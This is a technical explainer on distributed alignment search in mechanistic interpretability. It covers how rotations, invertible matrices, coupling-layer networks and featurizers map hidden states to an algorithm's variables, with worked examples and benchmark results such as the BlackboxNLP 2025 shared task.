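# Non-linear and hypernetwork-generated alignment maps in distributed alignment search

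## How distributed alignment search works with a rotation

Distributed alignment search (DAS) is a mechanistic interpretability method for testing whether a neural network solves a task using a particular algorithm. A researcher first proposes the algorithm as a small program with named intermediate variables. DAS then searches the network's internal activity for quantities that play the role of those variables. To test a candidate, the researcher intervenes on it and checks whether the network's output changes as the algorithm predicts. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced DAS with a search over rotations of the network's internal vectors.

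A rotation is a restricted kind of function, and researchers have since replaced it with more flexible ones: invertible neural networks, multilayer perceptrons, and subspaces that a second network generates for each concept. These can detect variables that no rotation isolates, but a sufficiently flexible function can also make an algorithm fit a network that does not use that algorithm. All the variants keep most of the original procedure and change the function that relates the network's internal state to the algorithm's variables.

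### Hidden states, algorithms and swaps

A neural network computes with vectors, which are lists of numbers. Each layer multiplies its input vector by a matrix of learned weights, adds a learned constant to each entry, and applies a simple non-linear function, commonly the ReLU, which replaces negative entries with zero. The vector that one layer passes to the next is called a hidden state. Its entries are the activations of individual neurons, and the number of entries, d, is the width of the layer. Anyone with the weights can read a hidden state, and can also overwrite it and run the remaining layers on the altered vector. Distributed alignment search (DAS) relies on this kind of overwriting.

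The standard example is the hierarchical equality task, which psychologists have long used to test relational reasoning. The input is four objects, x1 to x4, each a vector of random numbers, and the correct output is the truth value of (x1 = x2) = (x3 = x4). The output is true when both pairs match or neither does, so (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) are true and (A, B, C, C) is false. Geiger and colleagues trained a three-layer ReLU network on 1.92 million such inputs until it made no errors, even on objects absent from the training data.

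A network with perfect accuracy could still reach its answers in several ways. The DAS experiments compared three candidate algorithms:

- Both equalities: compute whether x1 = x2, compute whether x3 = x4, then compare the two truth values. This algorithm has two intermediate variables.
- Left equality: compute whether x1 = x2, store the truth value, and do everything else in one final step.
- Identity of the first argument: copy x1 into a variable and leave all the comparing to the final step.

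All three algorithms give the right answer on every input, so ordinary outputs cannot show which of them, if any, the network implements. Their outputs can differ, however, when an intermediate value is replaced. Suppose the base input, which the program processes, is (A, A, B, C), and the source input, which supplies the replacement value, is (D, D, E, F). The base has a matching left pair and a non-matching right pair, so its answer is false. The left pair matches in the source too, so replacing the left equality algorithm's variable with its source value leaves the output false. In the identity algorithm, the replacement substitutes D for one A. The final step then compares D with A and B with C, finds no match in either pair, and outputs true.

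This operation is an interchange intervention, and it can also be done on a network. We run the network on the source and record part of a hidden state, then run the network on the base, overwrite that part with the recorded numbers, and finish the computation. If that part carries the left equality, the output should stay false in the example above, but flip to true for a source such as (D, E, F, F), whose left pair does not match. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network when interventions on the algorithm and corresponding interventions on the network have matching effects.

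### Why neurons are a poor unit

Such a test requires choosing which part of the hidden state to swap. Earlier work on causal abstraction assumed that each variable occupies its own group of neurons and tried groups one by one. There are too many groups to try them all, since even 32 neurons contain about 600 million groups of 16. A variable also may not occupy a group of neurons.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a network of two hidden neurons that computes the logical AND of two inputs, p and q, each 0 or 1. Its hidden state is the pair (p, q) turned by 20 degrees:

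$$h_1 = 0.94\,p - 0.34\,q, \qquad h_2 = 0.34\,p + 0.94\,q$$

The network outputs true when h₁ + h₂ exceeds 1.8, which happens only for p = q = 1. The obvious algorithm stores p in one variable and q in another, then takes the AND. If the base is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 1), swapping the variable for p gives the algorithm p = 1 and q = 1, so it outputs true. If we assume the first neuron stores p, the corresponding swap sets that neuron to its source value of 0.60. The second neuron keeps its base value of 0.94, so the sum is 1.54 and the network outputs false. The two outputs differ, so the algorithm fails the test when its variables are aligned with individual neurons.

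If we instead rotate the hidden state back by 20 degrees, its two coordinates are p and q. Swapping the first coordinate and then reapplying the 20-degree rotation gives the state (0.60, 1.28). The sum is 1.88 and the network outputs true, as the algorithm predicts. The network does contain both variables, in a coordinate system that does not line up with the neurons. The correct angle is visible in this toy network's weights, but in a trained network it is not known in advance, so DAS learns it.

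### One training step

DAS keeps the network and the algorithm frozen and adjusts only the rotation. Each training step uses a base input b, a source input s and one variable of the algorithm.

1. Run the network on both inputs up to a chosen layer and record the hidden states $h_b$ and $h_s$.
2. Rotate both states by multiplying them with an orthogonal d × d matrix Q.
3. In the rotated base state, replace the first k coordinates with the first k coordinates of the rotated source state.
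4. Rotate back by multiplying with $Q^\top$, the inverse of Q.
5. Run the remaining layers from the resulting vector $h'$ and read off the network's output probabilities.
6. Swap the variable in the algorithm, using the same base and source, and note the algorithm's output $y^*$.
7. Change Q slightly, by gradient descent, so that the network gives $y^*$ a higher probability.

The three middle operations collapse into one short formula. Let R be the k × d matrix that consists of the first k rows of Q, and let $R_\perp$ hold the other d − k rows. The rows are orthonormal, meaning that each has length one and is perpendicular to all the others. Rotating, swapping and rotating back gives

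$$h' = R^\top R\,h_s + R_\perp^\top R_\perp\,h_b .$$

Because Q is orthogonal, $R^\top R + R_\perp^\top R_\perp$ is the identity matrix. Substituting for the second product leaves

$$h' = h_b + R^\top R\,(h_s - h_b).$$

The matrix $R^\top R$ projects a vector onto the k-dimensional subspace that the rows of R span. The intervention therefore takes the difference between the source state and the base state, projects it onto the subspace, and adds the result to the base state. The part of the base state outside the subspace does not change. In the AND network, R is the single row (0.94, 0.34), and the formula reproduces the state (0.60, 1.28).

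The formula also cuts the cost. DAS needs only the k rows of R, so a 2-dimensional subspace of a 512-dimensional state takes 1,024 numbers, against about 260,000 for the whole matrix. When an algorithm has several variables, each receives its own block of rows and may draw on its own source input, and the corrections add up:

$$h' = h_b + \sum_j R_j^\top R_j\,(h_{s_j} - h_b).$$

For both equalities, the training data mix swaps of a single variable with swaps of both variables from two different sources.

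The training objective is the cross-entropy between the network's output after the swap and the output of the algorithm after the corresponding swap:

$$\mathcal{L}(R) = -\sum_{(b,s)} \log p\,(y^*_{b,s} \mid h'_{b,s}),$$

where p is the probability that the network assigns to an output when its remaining layers run from h′. The loss is small when the network reliably produces the algorithm's counterfactual answers. For reporting, researchers use interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of interventions after which the network's top-ranked output equals $y^*$:

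$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(b,s)\in D} \mathbf{1}\big[\arg\max_y\, p\,(y \mid h'_{b,s}) = y^*_{b,s}\big].$$

D is a set of base and source pairs, preferably ones not used in training. An IIA of 1 on all possible pairs would mean that the algorithm and the network agree under every such swap. If base and source are always the same input, the swap does nothing, and IIA measures how often the algorithm and the network agree on unaltered inputs.

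### Results on hierarchical equality

Geiger and colleagues built 640,000 training pairs for each algorithm and ran DAS separately on each of the network's three layers. They also varied the intervention size, the number k of rotated dimensions that stand for one variable. The labels were balanced, so chance is 0.50. These are the IIAs for layer 1:

| Layer width | Intervention size | Both equalities | Left equality | Identity of first argument |
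|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.51 |
| 16 | 2 | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 8 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.52 |
| 32 | 2 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.52 |
| 32 | 4 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.51 |
| 32 | 16 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.49 |
| Best window of neurons | | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| Rotation rounded to neurons | | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.46 |

"Both equalities" fits best. At width 16, with eight dimensions for each variable, practically every swap had the predicted effect, and with one dimension for each variable, 88% did. The last two rows of the table are baselines that use whole neurons. One searches over windows of adjacent neurons, and the other replaces the learned rotation with the nearest matrix that only reorders neurons and flips signs. Neither comes close, so the two truth values are spread across the neurons of layer 1.

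The identity algorithm stayed near chance in every layer. Geiger and colleagues also learned a further rotation inside the subspace for left equality, to test whether that subspace contains a separate copy of x1. The IIA was 0.50 or 0.51. The network seems to store whether the left pair matches without storing the objects' identities in the same subspace.

The same check gave a different result in their other experiment, which used the language model BERT after training on an inference task. Two sentences differ in one word, and the model must predict whether the first entails the second. An algorithm with one variable for negation and one for the entailment relation between the two words reached an IIA of 1.00 in layer 9, with 256 of 768 dimensions for each variable. But the entailment subspace split almost perfectly into separate representations of the two words themselves, with IIAs of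 0.97 and 0.98, which left later layers to compute the relation between them. A perfect IIA for a variable therefore doesn't rule out that its subspace encodes finer-grained variables.

The published IIA figures are the best of three random starting points, measured on the same pairs that trained the rotation. Memorisation probably doesn't explain them, since a 16 × 16 matrix has 256 entries and there were 640,000 pairs. The dependence on starting points is a bigger concern. At width 16 and size 8, IIA was only 0.90 for left equality but 1.00 for both equalities. A rotation that isolates both truth values also isolates the left one, so if both figures come from the same frozen network, a better rotation existed and gradient descent missed it. It is safer to read an IIA as a lower bound on the best fit a rotation can achieve.

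The peak IIA for both equalities also fell from 0.67 in layer 2 to 0.53 in layer 3. By layer 3, the network may have merged the two truth values into its answer, or it may still hold them separately in a form that no rotation isolates. The IIAs of a rotation cannot distinguish these cases.

### Choosing the intervention size

In plain DAS, the researcher chooses k in advance. A value that is too small misses part of the variable, as the rise from 0.88 to 1.00 in the table suggests, and one that is too large includes unrelated information. Finding the right size requires training a separate rotation for each candidate, which means up to 1,024 runs for a state with 1,024 dimensions. In practice, people try a handful of sizes, which may not include the right one.

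Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, removed this search with a variant, Boundless DAS, that learns the size together with the rotation. The rotated coordinates have a fixed order, and each variable of the algorithm receives the stretch between two boundaries, $b_j$ and $b_{j+1}$. The boundaries are ordinary trainable numbers and can fall between whole coordinates. Coordinate i belongs to variable j with the weight

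$$M_i = \sigma\!\left(\frac{i - b_j}{\beta}\right)\cdot\sigma\!\left(\frac{b_{j+1} - i}{\beta}\right),$$

where σ is the sigmoid, a function that rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The weight is close to 1 inside the stretch and close to 0 outside it. A coordinate with weight 0.3 takes 30 per cent of its new value from the source and 70 per cent from the base. The temperature β controls how sharp the edges are. Early in training the edges are gradual, so gradient descent can tell whether moving a boundary would help. Training then lowers β towards zero, which pushes the weights towards 0 or 1, and for evaluation the researchers round them. What remains is an ordinary swap of whole coordinates, with a size that nobody had to choose.

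This made the method practical on a much larger model. Wu and colleagues applied it to Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters and hidden states of width 4,096. The prompts ask it to say yes only if an amount lies between two prices, and Alpaca gets this right 85 per cent of the time. They tested four algorithms:

- an algorithm that checks only whether the amount exceeds the lower price had a highest IIA of 0.90;
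- one that checks both prices and combines the results had 0.86;
- one that measures the distance from the midpoint of the interval had 0.70;
- one that stores the whole interval as a single variable had 0.72.

A random rotation already gives an IIA of about 0.50 for the price-checking algorithms and about 0.60 for the others, because the original answer often remains correct after a swap. An IIA of 0.72 is therefore a weak result. At the layer and token position where the learned rotation scored 0.83 for the algorithm that checks both prices, a random rotation scored 0.53. IIA can also exceed the model's accuracy on the task, because a swap sometimes puts the model in a better state than the one it reached on its own.

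When Boundless DAS found a variable, the range of dimensions assigned to it narrowed to 5 to 10 per cent of the space, roughly 200 to 400 dimensions, while IIA held steady. When it found no variable, the range shrank to zero.

The rotation-based method remains in use. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026) trained Boundless DAS on six language models to learn how they choose a pronoun for a person in a story. They compared three mechanisms: recalling the pronoun the text gave that person, following the stereotype of the person's occupation, and repeating the most recent pronoun. They found a subspace for every mechanism in every model. In the 9-billion-parameter Gemma-2, the IIAs were 1.00 for recall, 0.90 for stereotype and 1.00 for recency. Trinley and colleagues caution that mechanisms can score alike simply because they often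 predict the same pronoun. A high IIA for one mechanism therefore does not rule out the others. When they froze each rotation and tested it on data designed for the other mechanisms, recall and stereotype behaved like one overlapping subspace, separate from recency's.

### The rotation as an added assumption

The theory behind DAS allows maps other than rotations. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) defines the swap for any bijective map, which is a function with an exact inverse, and treats DAS as the special case in which the map is an orthogonal matrix. The map must be invertible so that translating a hidden state into new coordinates and back, with no change in between, recovers the original state. Otherwise the translation itself would disturb the network.

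Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, give this function the name alignment map. For each layer, an alignment map φ turns the hidden state into an equal number of latent variables. The researcher assigns some of these to each variable of the algorithm and leaves the rest unassigned. An intervention then has the general form

$$h' = \phi^{-1}\big(\mathrm{swap}_k(\phi(h_b),\ \phi(h_s))\big),$$

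where $\mathrm{swap}_k$ replaces the k latent variables that stand for the variable in question. If φ is multiplication by Q, this is the procedure above. (Standard code allows Q to reflect as well as rotate, which, as Sutter and colleagues note, makes the map no more powerful.) If φ leaves the state unchanged, the method is back to swapping neurons.

With a rotation, the change to the base state is always $R^\top R(h_s - h_b)$, which depends only on the difference between the two states and lies in the same k-dimensional subspace for every base input. A general bijection guarantees neither property, and the same source value can move two base states in quite different directions.

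Restricting φ to rotations therefore assumes that networks encode an algorithm's variables in linear subspaces of their activations. Much interpretability work relies on this assumption, called the linear representation hypothesis, and the success of DAS on hierarchical equality is some evidence for it in that case. The definition of causal abstraction does not imply the hypothesis.

In an appendix to the original DAS paper, Geiger and colleagues acknowledged that a rotation will give an imperfect IIA if a variable lies on a curved surface in activation space, and that an invertible neural network may suit better. They left the idea for later work because such maps are hard to train and because the linear connections between layers make it unlikely that anyone will need them. The second reason has some merit, because the next layer first multiplies the hidden state by a matrix, and a variable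 in a linear subspace is the easiest kind for it to use. But that layer then applies a non-linear function, and several neurons together can respond to a curved feature. Sutter and colleagues therefore see no reason in principle why a network built from non-linear functions should store everything linearly, and they cite a growing number of studies that report non-linear encodings.

The assumption makes a low IIA hard to interpret. The network may not use the algorithm, or it may encode the algorithm's variables in a way that no rotation can separate. The search may also have looked at the wrong layer or stopped at a poor rotation. Wu and colleagues say that Boundless DAS could miss variables with a highly non-linear encoding, and that a failed search does not prove that the variables are absent. The direct remedy is to make φ non-linear but still exactly invertible, for example with a reversible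 network built from coupling layers. However, a high IIA then becomes hard to interpret too. Sutter and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild conditions, some bijection will fit any algorithm to any network that solves the task.

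## Replacing the rotation with a neural network

An alignment map can be any bijection. The functions one might choose range roughly in expressive power from the identity, which leaves the hidden state unchanged, to an ordinary multilayer perceptron (MLP), a stack of fully connected layers. An MLP generally has no inverse, so it is not strictly an alignment map.

| Map | Where a variable can lie | How to undo the map |
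|---|---|---|
| Identity | a group of neurons | nothing to undo |
| Rotation | a linear subspace at right angles to the rest | transpose the matrix |
| Any invertible matrix | a linear subspace at any angle to the rest | invert the matrix |
| Stacked coupling layers | a curved surface | subtract, layer by layer |
| Unrestricted MLP | almost anywhere | no exact inverse in general |

The identity map has no parameters, so the only thing to learn is which neurons belong to which variable. Sutter and colleagues do this greedily, adding one neuron at a time to each variable's group and choosing the neurons that give the lowest DAS loss, until the groups reach a maximum size. A rotation can also isolate a variable that is spread over many neurons, but the subspaces for different variables must be orthogonal.

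### Any invertible matrix

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, drop this restriction. Their alignment map multiplies the hidden state by a matrix W that has to be invertible but need not be orthogonal, and the swap becomes

$$h' = W^{-1}\big((I - D)\,W h_b + D\,W h_s\big),$$

where I is the identity matrix and D has ones on its diagonal at the positions of the variable and zeros everywhere else. Setting W to the identity gives a swap of neurons, and an orthogonal W gives the rotation procedure.

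The difference becomes clearer if we let B be the first k rows of W and A the first k columns of its inverse. The formula then reduces to

$$h' = h_b + A\,B\,(h_s - h_b).$$

B extracts the variable's value from the base and source states, and A inserts the difference into the base state. With a rotation, A is the transpose of B, so extraction and insertion use the same directions. Suppose a two-neuron state stores p along (1, 0) and q along (0.6, 0.8), so h = (p + 0.6q, 0.8q). The base has p = 0 and q = 1, so its state is (0.6, 0.8). The source has p = 1 and q = 0, so its state is (1, 0). Replacing only p in the base should give p = 1 and q = 1, which is the state (1.6, 0.8).

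The only direction that ignores q is (0.8, −0.6). A rotation that both reads and writes p along this direction produces (1.24, 0.32), which correctly sets p to 1 but changes q from 1 to 0.4. If later layers treat any q above 0.5 as true, the output may now be wrong, and the IIA would fall even though the network stores both variables linearly. A general matrix can read p with the row (1, −0.75) and write it along (1, 0), which gives exactly (1.6, 0.8), the state for p = 1 and q = 1.

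Replacing the rotation with an invertible matrix keeps the alignment map linear. The change to the base state depends only on the difference between the source and base states, and it always lies in the span of the same k directions. The method therefore still assumes the linear representation hypothesis and cannot isolate a variable with a curved encoding.

Many differences between alignment maps have no effect on the swap. Suppose we take any map and apply one invertible function to the block of k latent variables that we swap, and another to the block containing the rest. These functions can stretch, rotate or bend the values within their blocks. Mapping back to the hidden state applies each function's inverse to the same block, so the two cancel and the hidden state after the swap is the same as without them. The result of DAS therefore depends only on how the map divides the state into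 blocks.

Rotations are easy to invert because the inverse of an orthogonal matrix is its transpose. *Training Invertible Linear Layers through Rank-One Perturbations* (Krämer, Köhler and Noé, 2020) describes the problems with inverting general matrices. Inverting a d × d matrix takes O(d³) operations and does not parallelise well. Gradient descent can also push the matrix close to a singular (non-invertible) one, which makes the computed inverse inaccurate.

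They solve this by freezing the matrix and training only a correction to it, the product of a column vector and a row vector. A standard formula then gives the inverse of the corrected matrix in time proportional to d². At regular intervals they merge the correction into the matrix, unless they see from the determinant that the inverse is becoming unreliable. On matrices of dimension 4,096, the width of Alpaca's hidden states, their method ran about a hundred times faster than explicit inversion.

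Krämer and colleagues considered generative models, which need the whole inverse. DAS doesn't need all of it, because its swap uses only A and B. If C is any d × k matrix for which BC is invertible, then A = C(BC)⁻¹ meets the requirement, and the only inverse needed is that of the k × k matrix BC.

### Coupling layers

Most non-linear networks have no inverse. A ReLU turns both −1 and −2 into 0, and nothing in the output records which of them it was. Coupling layers get around this by keeping a copy of whatever the non-linear part has processed. An additive coupling layer splits its input into two halves, x₁ and x₂, and computes

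$$y_1 = x_1 + F(x_2), \qquad y_2 = x_2 + G(y_1),$$

where F and G are small neural networks. Running the two steps in reverse order gives the inverse:

$$x_2 = y_2 - G(y_1), \qquad x_1 = y_1 - F(x_2).$$

F and G need not be invertible, because the inverse only evaluates them forwards. The output contains y₁, so we can compute G(y₁) again and subtract it from y₂ to recover x₂. We can then compute F(x₂) and subtract it from y₁ to recover x₁. For example, suppose F(u) = u² and G(u) = |u|, neither of which has an inverse, and the input is (3, −2). The output is y₁ = 3 + 4 = 7 and y₂ = −2 + 7 = 5. In the other direction, x₂ = 5 − 7 = −2 and x₁ = 7 − 4 = 3. F gives the same value for 2 and −2, but this causes no ambiguity, because we recover x₂ before computing F(x₂).

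A stack of such layers is a reversible residual network, or RevNet. RevNets were introduced in 2017 to save memory during training, since a network that can recompute its activations from its output does not have to store them. Sutter and colleagues use them as non-linear alignment maps.

One coupling layer can isolate some variables that no matrix can. Suppose a network stores a variable v added to the square of another quantity q, so that its state is (v + q², q). A base with v = 0 and q = 2 has the state (4, 2), and a source with v = 1 and q = 0 has the state (1, 0). A coupling layer with F(u) = −u² and G = 0 maps these to (0, 2) and (1, 0), where the first entry is v. Replacing the base's first entry with the source's gives (1, 2), and the layer's inverse maps this to (5, 2), the state for v = 1 and q = 2. Swapping the first neuron directly would have given (1, 2), the state for v = −3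 and q = 2.

However, a single layer shifts x₁ by an amount that depends only on x₂, so it cannot add the product of two entries of x₁ to a third entry of x₁. A later layer can do this, because by then the second half contains non-linear functions of the first half. The capacity of a RevNet thus depends on its depth (the number of coupling layers) and its hidden size (the width of the layers inside F and G). A larger hidden size lets each shift be a more complicated function, and greater depth lets the shifts build on one another. Given enough of both, a RevNet can also reproduce what the linear maps do.

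Sutter and colleagues used a RevNet of depth 10 and hidden size 16 for most of their work on hierarchical equality, where the hidden state has 16 entries. If F and G each have one hidden layer, this RevNet has 5,120 weights, whereas a 16-dimensional rotation has 120 free angles. For a state with 1,024 entries, a RevNet of depth 8 and hidden size 64 would have 1,048,576 weights, as many as a 1,024 × 1,024 matrix, so the number of weights is a poor guide to expressive power. An experimenter can vary the map's power gradually by changing the depth and hidden size. Sutter and colleagues found that IIA rises with the map's power, even on networks with random weights.

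If F and G are continuous, so is the whole stack, however deep it is. A continuous function from a circle to a single number must give at least two points on the circle the same number, so a variable whose values fill a complete circle needs two latent variables.

Normalizing flows often use a stronger version, the affine coupling layer, which also rescales the half that it changes:

$$y_1 = x_1 \odot \exp(s(x_2)) + t(x_2), \qquad y_2 = x_2.$$

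Here s and t are again arbitrary networks and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. To invert the layer, we compute s and t again, subtract t(x₂) and multiply by exp(−s(x₂)). The exponential keeps the scale above zero, so we can always undo the scaling. The layer leaves x₂ unchanged, so the next layer swaps the roles of the two halves.

Unlike an additive layer, an affine layer can change the volume of a region. Scaling a whole block by a constant factor doesn't affect DAS, because the factor cancels when the map is inverted, but scaling by a factor that depends on the rest of the state does. For example, if a network stores p multiplied by exp(q) in one neuron and q in another, a single affine layer can recover p and leave q unchanged. No stack of additive layers can reproduce this map, because it changes volumes by a factor that varies with q.

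Changing the swap instead of the map can also make DAS non-linear. The talk *Roots for Verbs*, at Heidelberg University, presented a variant that treats the activations as points in hyperbolic space, which has constant negative curvature. It moves the base state part of the way towards the source along the shortest path, so it doesn't completely replace any coordinate with the source's value.

### A flow without its density

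Researchers developed most coupling layers for normalizing flows, which have a different purpose from alignment maps. A flow models a probability distribution. It draws a vector u from a simple distribution, typically a multivariate normal, and passes it through an invertible and differentiable function T to obtain x = T(u). Papamakarios, Nalisnick and colleagues (2019), in *Normalizing Flows for Probabilistic Modeling and Inference*, give the density of x as

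$$p_x(x) = p_u\big(T^{-1}(x)\big)\,\big|\det J_{T^{-1}}(x)\big|,$$

where J is the matrix of partial derivatives of T⁻¹. The absolute value of its determinant measures how much T⁻¹ expands or shrinks a small region around x. Training usually maximises the logarithm of this density over a set of samples, which shapes T⁻¹ so that it turns the samples into something that looks like draws from the simple distribution. Coupling layers suit this purpose because their determinants are cheap to compute. The determinant is 1 for an additive layer, and for an affine layer it is the exponential of the sum of the entries of s. The method also allows stacking, because a chain of invertible functions is invertible and its determinant is the product of the individual determinants.

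DAS uses only the invertibility of these networks. Its cross-entropy loss has no simple distribution or determinant, and Sutter and colleagues train their RevNets on that loss alone. In *Non-linear Interventions on Large Language Models*, Kim (2026) used another invertible architecture, an i-ResNet, and also trained it through interchange interventions without a density term. No published DAS variant appears to train a density model.

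Suppose a flow were trained perfectly on a network's hidden states, with a standard normal as the simple distribution. Its latent variables would be independent, so combining k of them from one random input with the rest from another would give a vector with the same distribution as an ordinary latent vector. The inverse would then turn this vector into a hidden state as typical as those the network produces by itself. The DAS loss does not encourage this.

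A density could not replace the DAS loss, though, because rotating a standard normal vector leaves its distribution unchanged. The likelihood is therefore the same for latent variables that match the algorithm and for any rotated version of them. Training would have to combine the two objectives, and they could conflict. If two variables of the algorithm are correlated in the data, no map can give each of them its own latent variables and also make those latent variables independent. The closest method in the DAS literature is an auxiliary loss that Grant and colleagues added to Boundless DAS, which keeps swapped states close to natural ones without estimating a density.

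### Training and running the map

Training with a RevNet follows the same steps as training with a rotation. The RevNet converts the base state and the source state into latent vectors, and its inverse converts the mixed vector back. The gradient of the loss passes through the frozen layers, the inverse and both conversions, and updates the weights of F and G. As in plain DAS, the experimenter fixes the intervention size before training.

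After training, the experimenter freezes the map and measures IIA on held-out pairs. The experimenter can also use the map to extract a variable from a single input, since the variable's value lies in the k assigned entries of φ(h). However, DAS doesn't provide a way to interpret those entries. As Sutter and colleagues point out, the method mostly ignores how latent values correspond to values of the algorithm's variable and relies on the output alone. We have to label the latent vectors afterwards to know which ones mean "true".

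The non-linear map takes more computation than a rotation, for which DAS needs only the k rows that belong to the variable. A coupling stack mixes all the entries at every layer, and its inverse needs every latent variable, including the ones that the swap doesn't change. Each training pair therefore takes three complete passes through the map, or about 3 million multiplications with 1,024 entries, depth 8 and hidden size 64. This is small compared with the hundreds of millions of multiplications per token in a forward pass of a language model with 410 million parameters.

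The larger increase in compute comes from the number of runs. The network's depth and hidden size are varied in addition to the intervention size, layer and random seed, and every combination requires its own training run. For their main comparison on hierarchical equality, Sutter and colleagues trained each map from ten random seeds and reported both the best run and the average.

The inverse is exact in real arithmetic, but computers round the results. In the 32-bit format, numbers near 1,000,000 are 0.0625 apart. If x₁ is 0.1 and F(x₂) is 1,000,000, their sum rounds to 1,000,000.125, and subtracting F(x₂) gives 0.125 instead of 0.1. In the 16-bit format that many language models use, numbers near 1,000 are 0.5 apart. Each layer adds rounding errors, and F and G can amplify them in the next layer.

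Affine layers also lose precision when s is strongly negative, because they shrink x₁ to almost nothing and the inverse then magnifies the rounding error by the same factor. Designers therefore often keep s within a fixed range. A general matrix has the same problem when it is close to singular, but a rotation doesn't because it never stretches anything. The error is easy to measure by converting a set of hidden states and converting them back without a swap, then comparing the results with the originals.

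### What exact inversion guarantees

If the inverse is exact, swapping in values from a source identical to the base leaves the hidden state unchanged. The network therefore behaves the same on ordinary inputs, and any change in its output must come from the values the swap replaced.

Exactness also means that applying the map to the swapped state h′ gives the source's values in the k assigned entries and the base's values in the rest. Swapping the base's own values back in restores h_b. The map also loses no information, because two different hidden states never have the same latent vector. Any information the algorithm leaves out goes into the unassigned latent variables, which the swap does not change.

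None of this ensures that h′ resembles a state the network would produce on a real input. The inverse maps every latent vector to a hidden state, even when the vector combines values that never occur together. Grant and colleagues give a simple example in which the states fill a disc, and exchanging one coordinate between two points on its edge can give a point outside it. This happens even with the identity map and with rotations. A flexible map has more freedom over where it sends such combinations, because the DAS loss constrains them only through the network's output.

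### Featurizers without an exact inverse

An unrestricted MLP has no exact inverse, but one can train a second network to approximate it. The term featurizer covers both this case and the invertible maps. The general form has an encoder E, which turns a hidden state into features, and a decoder D, which turns features into a hidden state. The best-known example is the sparse autoencoder, which represents a hidden state with a large number of features of which only a few are active at any time. The gap between the original and the decoded version is the reconstruction error,

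$$e = h - D(E(h)).$$

The simplest approach swaps features, decodes the result and runs the rest of the network on the decoded state, ignoring the reconstruction error. Even an empty swap then replaces h with D(E(h)), which may by itself make the network perform worse, so a low IIA could reflect a poor decoder. One can estimate this effect by measuring the network's accuracy after empty swaps. Adding the squared reconstruction error to the training loss reduces the problem but rarely removes it.

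The usual remedy is to compute the error on the base state and add it back after the swap:

$$h' = D(f') + \big(h_b - D(E(h_b))\big),$$

where f′ contains the base features with some of them replaced by those of the source. If nothing changes, the decoded terms cancel and h′ equals h_b, so an empty swap has no effect, as with an exact inverse.

The error term does not restore the other guarantee, because it may contain part of the variable that we are trying to replace. Let the encoder apply a ReLU to each of two neurons, and let the decoder return the features unchanged. A base state (−2, 1) has the features (0, 1) and the error (−2, 0). A source state (3, 0) has the features (3, 0). Replacing the first feature gives (3, 1), and adding the error gives (1, 1). Encoding this state again gives a first feature of 1 instead of the intended 3, because the −2 in the error cancelled two thirds of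 the change. A failed swap with such a featurizer can therefore mean that the variable lies partly outside the features.

An expressive encoder creates the opposite risk. A trained encoder and decoder might produce the right output after every swap by using a variable that the encoder computes but the network does not. Invertible maps carry this risk too, since a RevNet can also compute new quantities and include them among its latent variables.

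### The benchmark and the BlackboxNLP shared task

These methods are hard to compare if every paper chooses its own tasks and networks. *MIB: A Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) proposed a common test with two tracks. The circuit localization track evaluates methods for finding the components and connections that matter most for a task. The causal variable localization track evaluates methods such as DAS and sparse autoencoders, which turn a hidden vector into features, by checking whether those features correspond to a given variable of an algorithm.

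The organisers of the BlackboxNLP workshop's 2025 shared task opened this benchmark to outside teams, and Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report the results. For the causal-variable track, a team uploads a trained featurizer, its trained inverse and a list of the feature positions that stand for the variable. The organisers then carry out interchange interventions on a private test set and calculate the IIA. Three tasks received entries:

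- RAVEL asks for facts about a city, with prompts such as "Paris is on the continent of". The variables are the city's continent, country and language, and a good featurizer changes one of them without changing the others.
- Two-digit addition has a variable for the carry. If the base is 13 + 25 and the source is 17 + 28, replacing the carry should turn the answer 38 into 48.
- Multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects have a variable for the position of the right answer in the list of options and another for the answer token that the model outputs.

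One team, Hirlimann and colleagues, entered two methods, and both extend the benchmark's DAS baseline. The non-linear featurizer inserts an MLP into the stage of training at which the method mixes features. The MLP computes

$$u = \mathrm{GeLU}(W_u x), \qquad \hat{x} = \tanh(W_d\,u),$$

where x is the feature vector, GeLU is a smooth relative of the ReLU, tanh squeezes every number into the range from −1 to 1, and W_u and W_d are learned matrices that increase the dimension and reduce it again. According to Arad and colleagues, the MLP operates only during training, and it lets the method go beyond weighted averages of base and source features. The orthogonal non-linear projection is a simpler version that leaves out the MLP and passes the features through the tanh alone. The team has published trained featurizers for Llama in cis-lmu's *causal-localization-submission-1*.

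The scores are IIAs in per cent. The first number is the average over layers and sets of counterfactual inputs, and the number in brackets is the best layer's score. A dash means the team made no entry.

| Task and model | Variable | DAS | Orthogonal | Non-linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAVEL, Llama-3.1 8B | continent | 75 (83) | 84 (89) | 83 (89) |
| RAVEL, Llama-3.1 8B | country | 58 (64) | 70 (79) | 70 (78) |
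| RAVEL, Llama-3.1 8B | language | 63 (70) | 72 (79) | 72 (79) |
| Addition, Llama-3.1 8B | carry | 54 (65) | 53 (65) | – |
| Multiple choice, Llama-3.1 8B | answer token | 94 (100) | – | 95 (100) |
| Multiple choice, Llama-3.1 8B | answer position | 77 (91) | – | 81 (94) |
| Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | answer token | 86 (95) | 90 (98) | 89 (98) |
| Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | answer position | 78 (100) | 78 (100) | 81 (100) |

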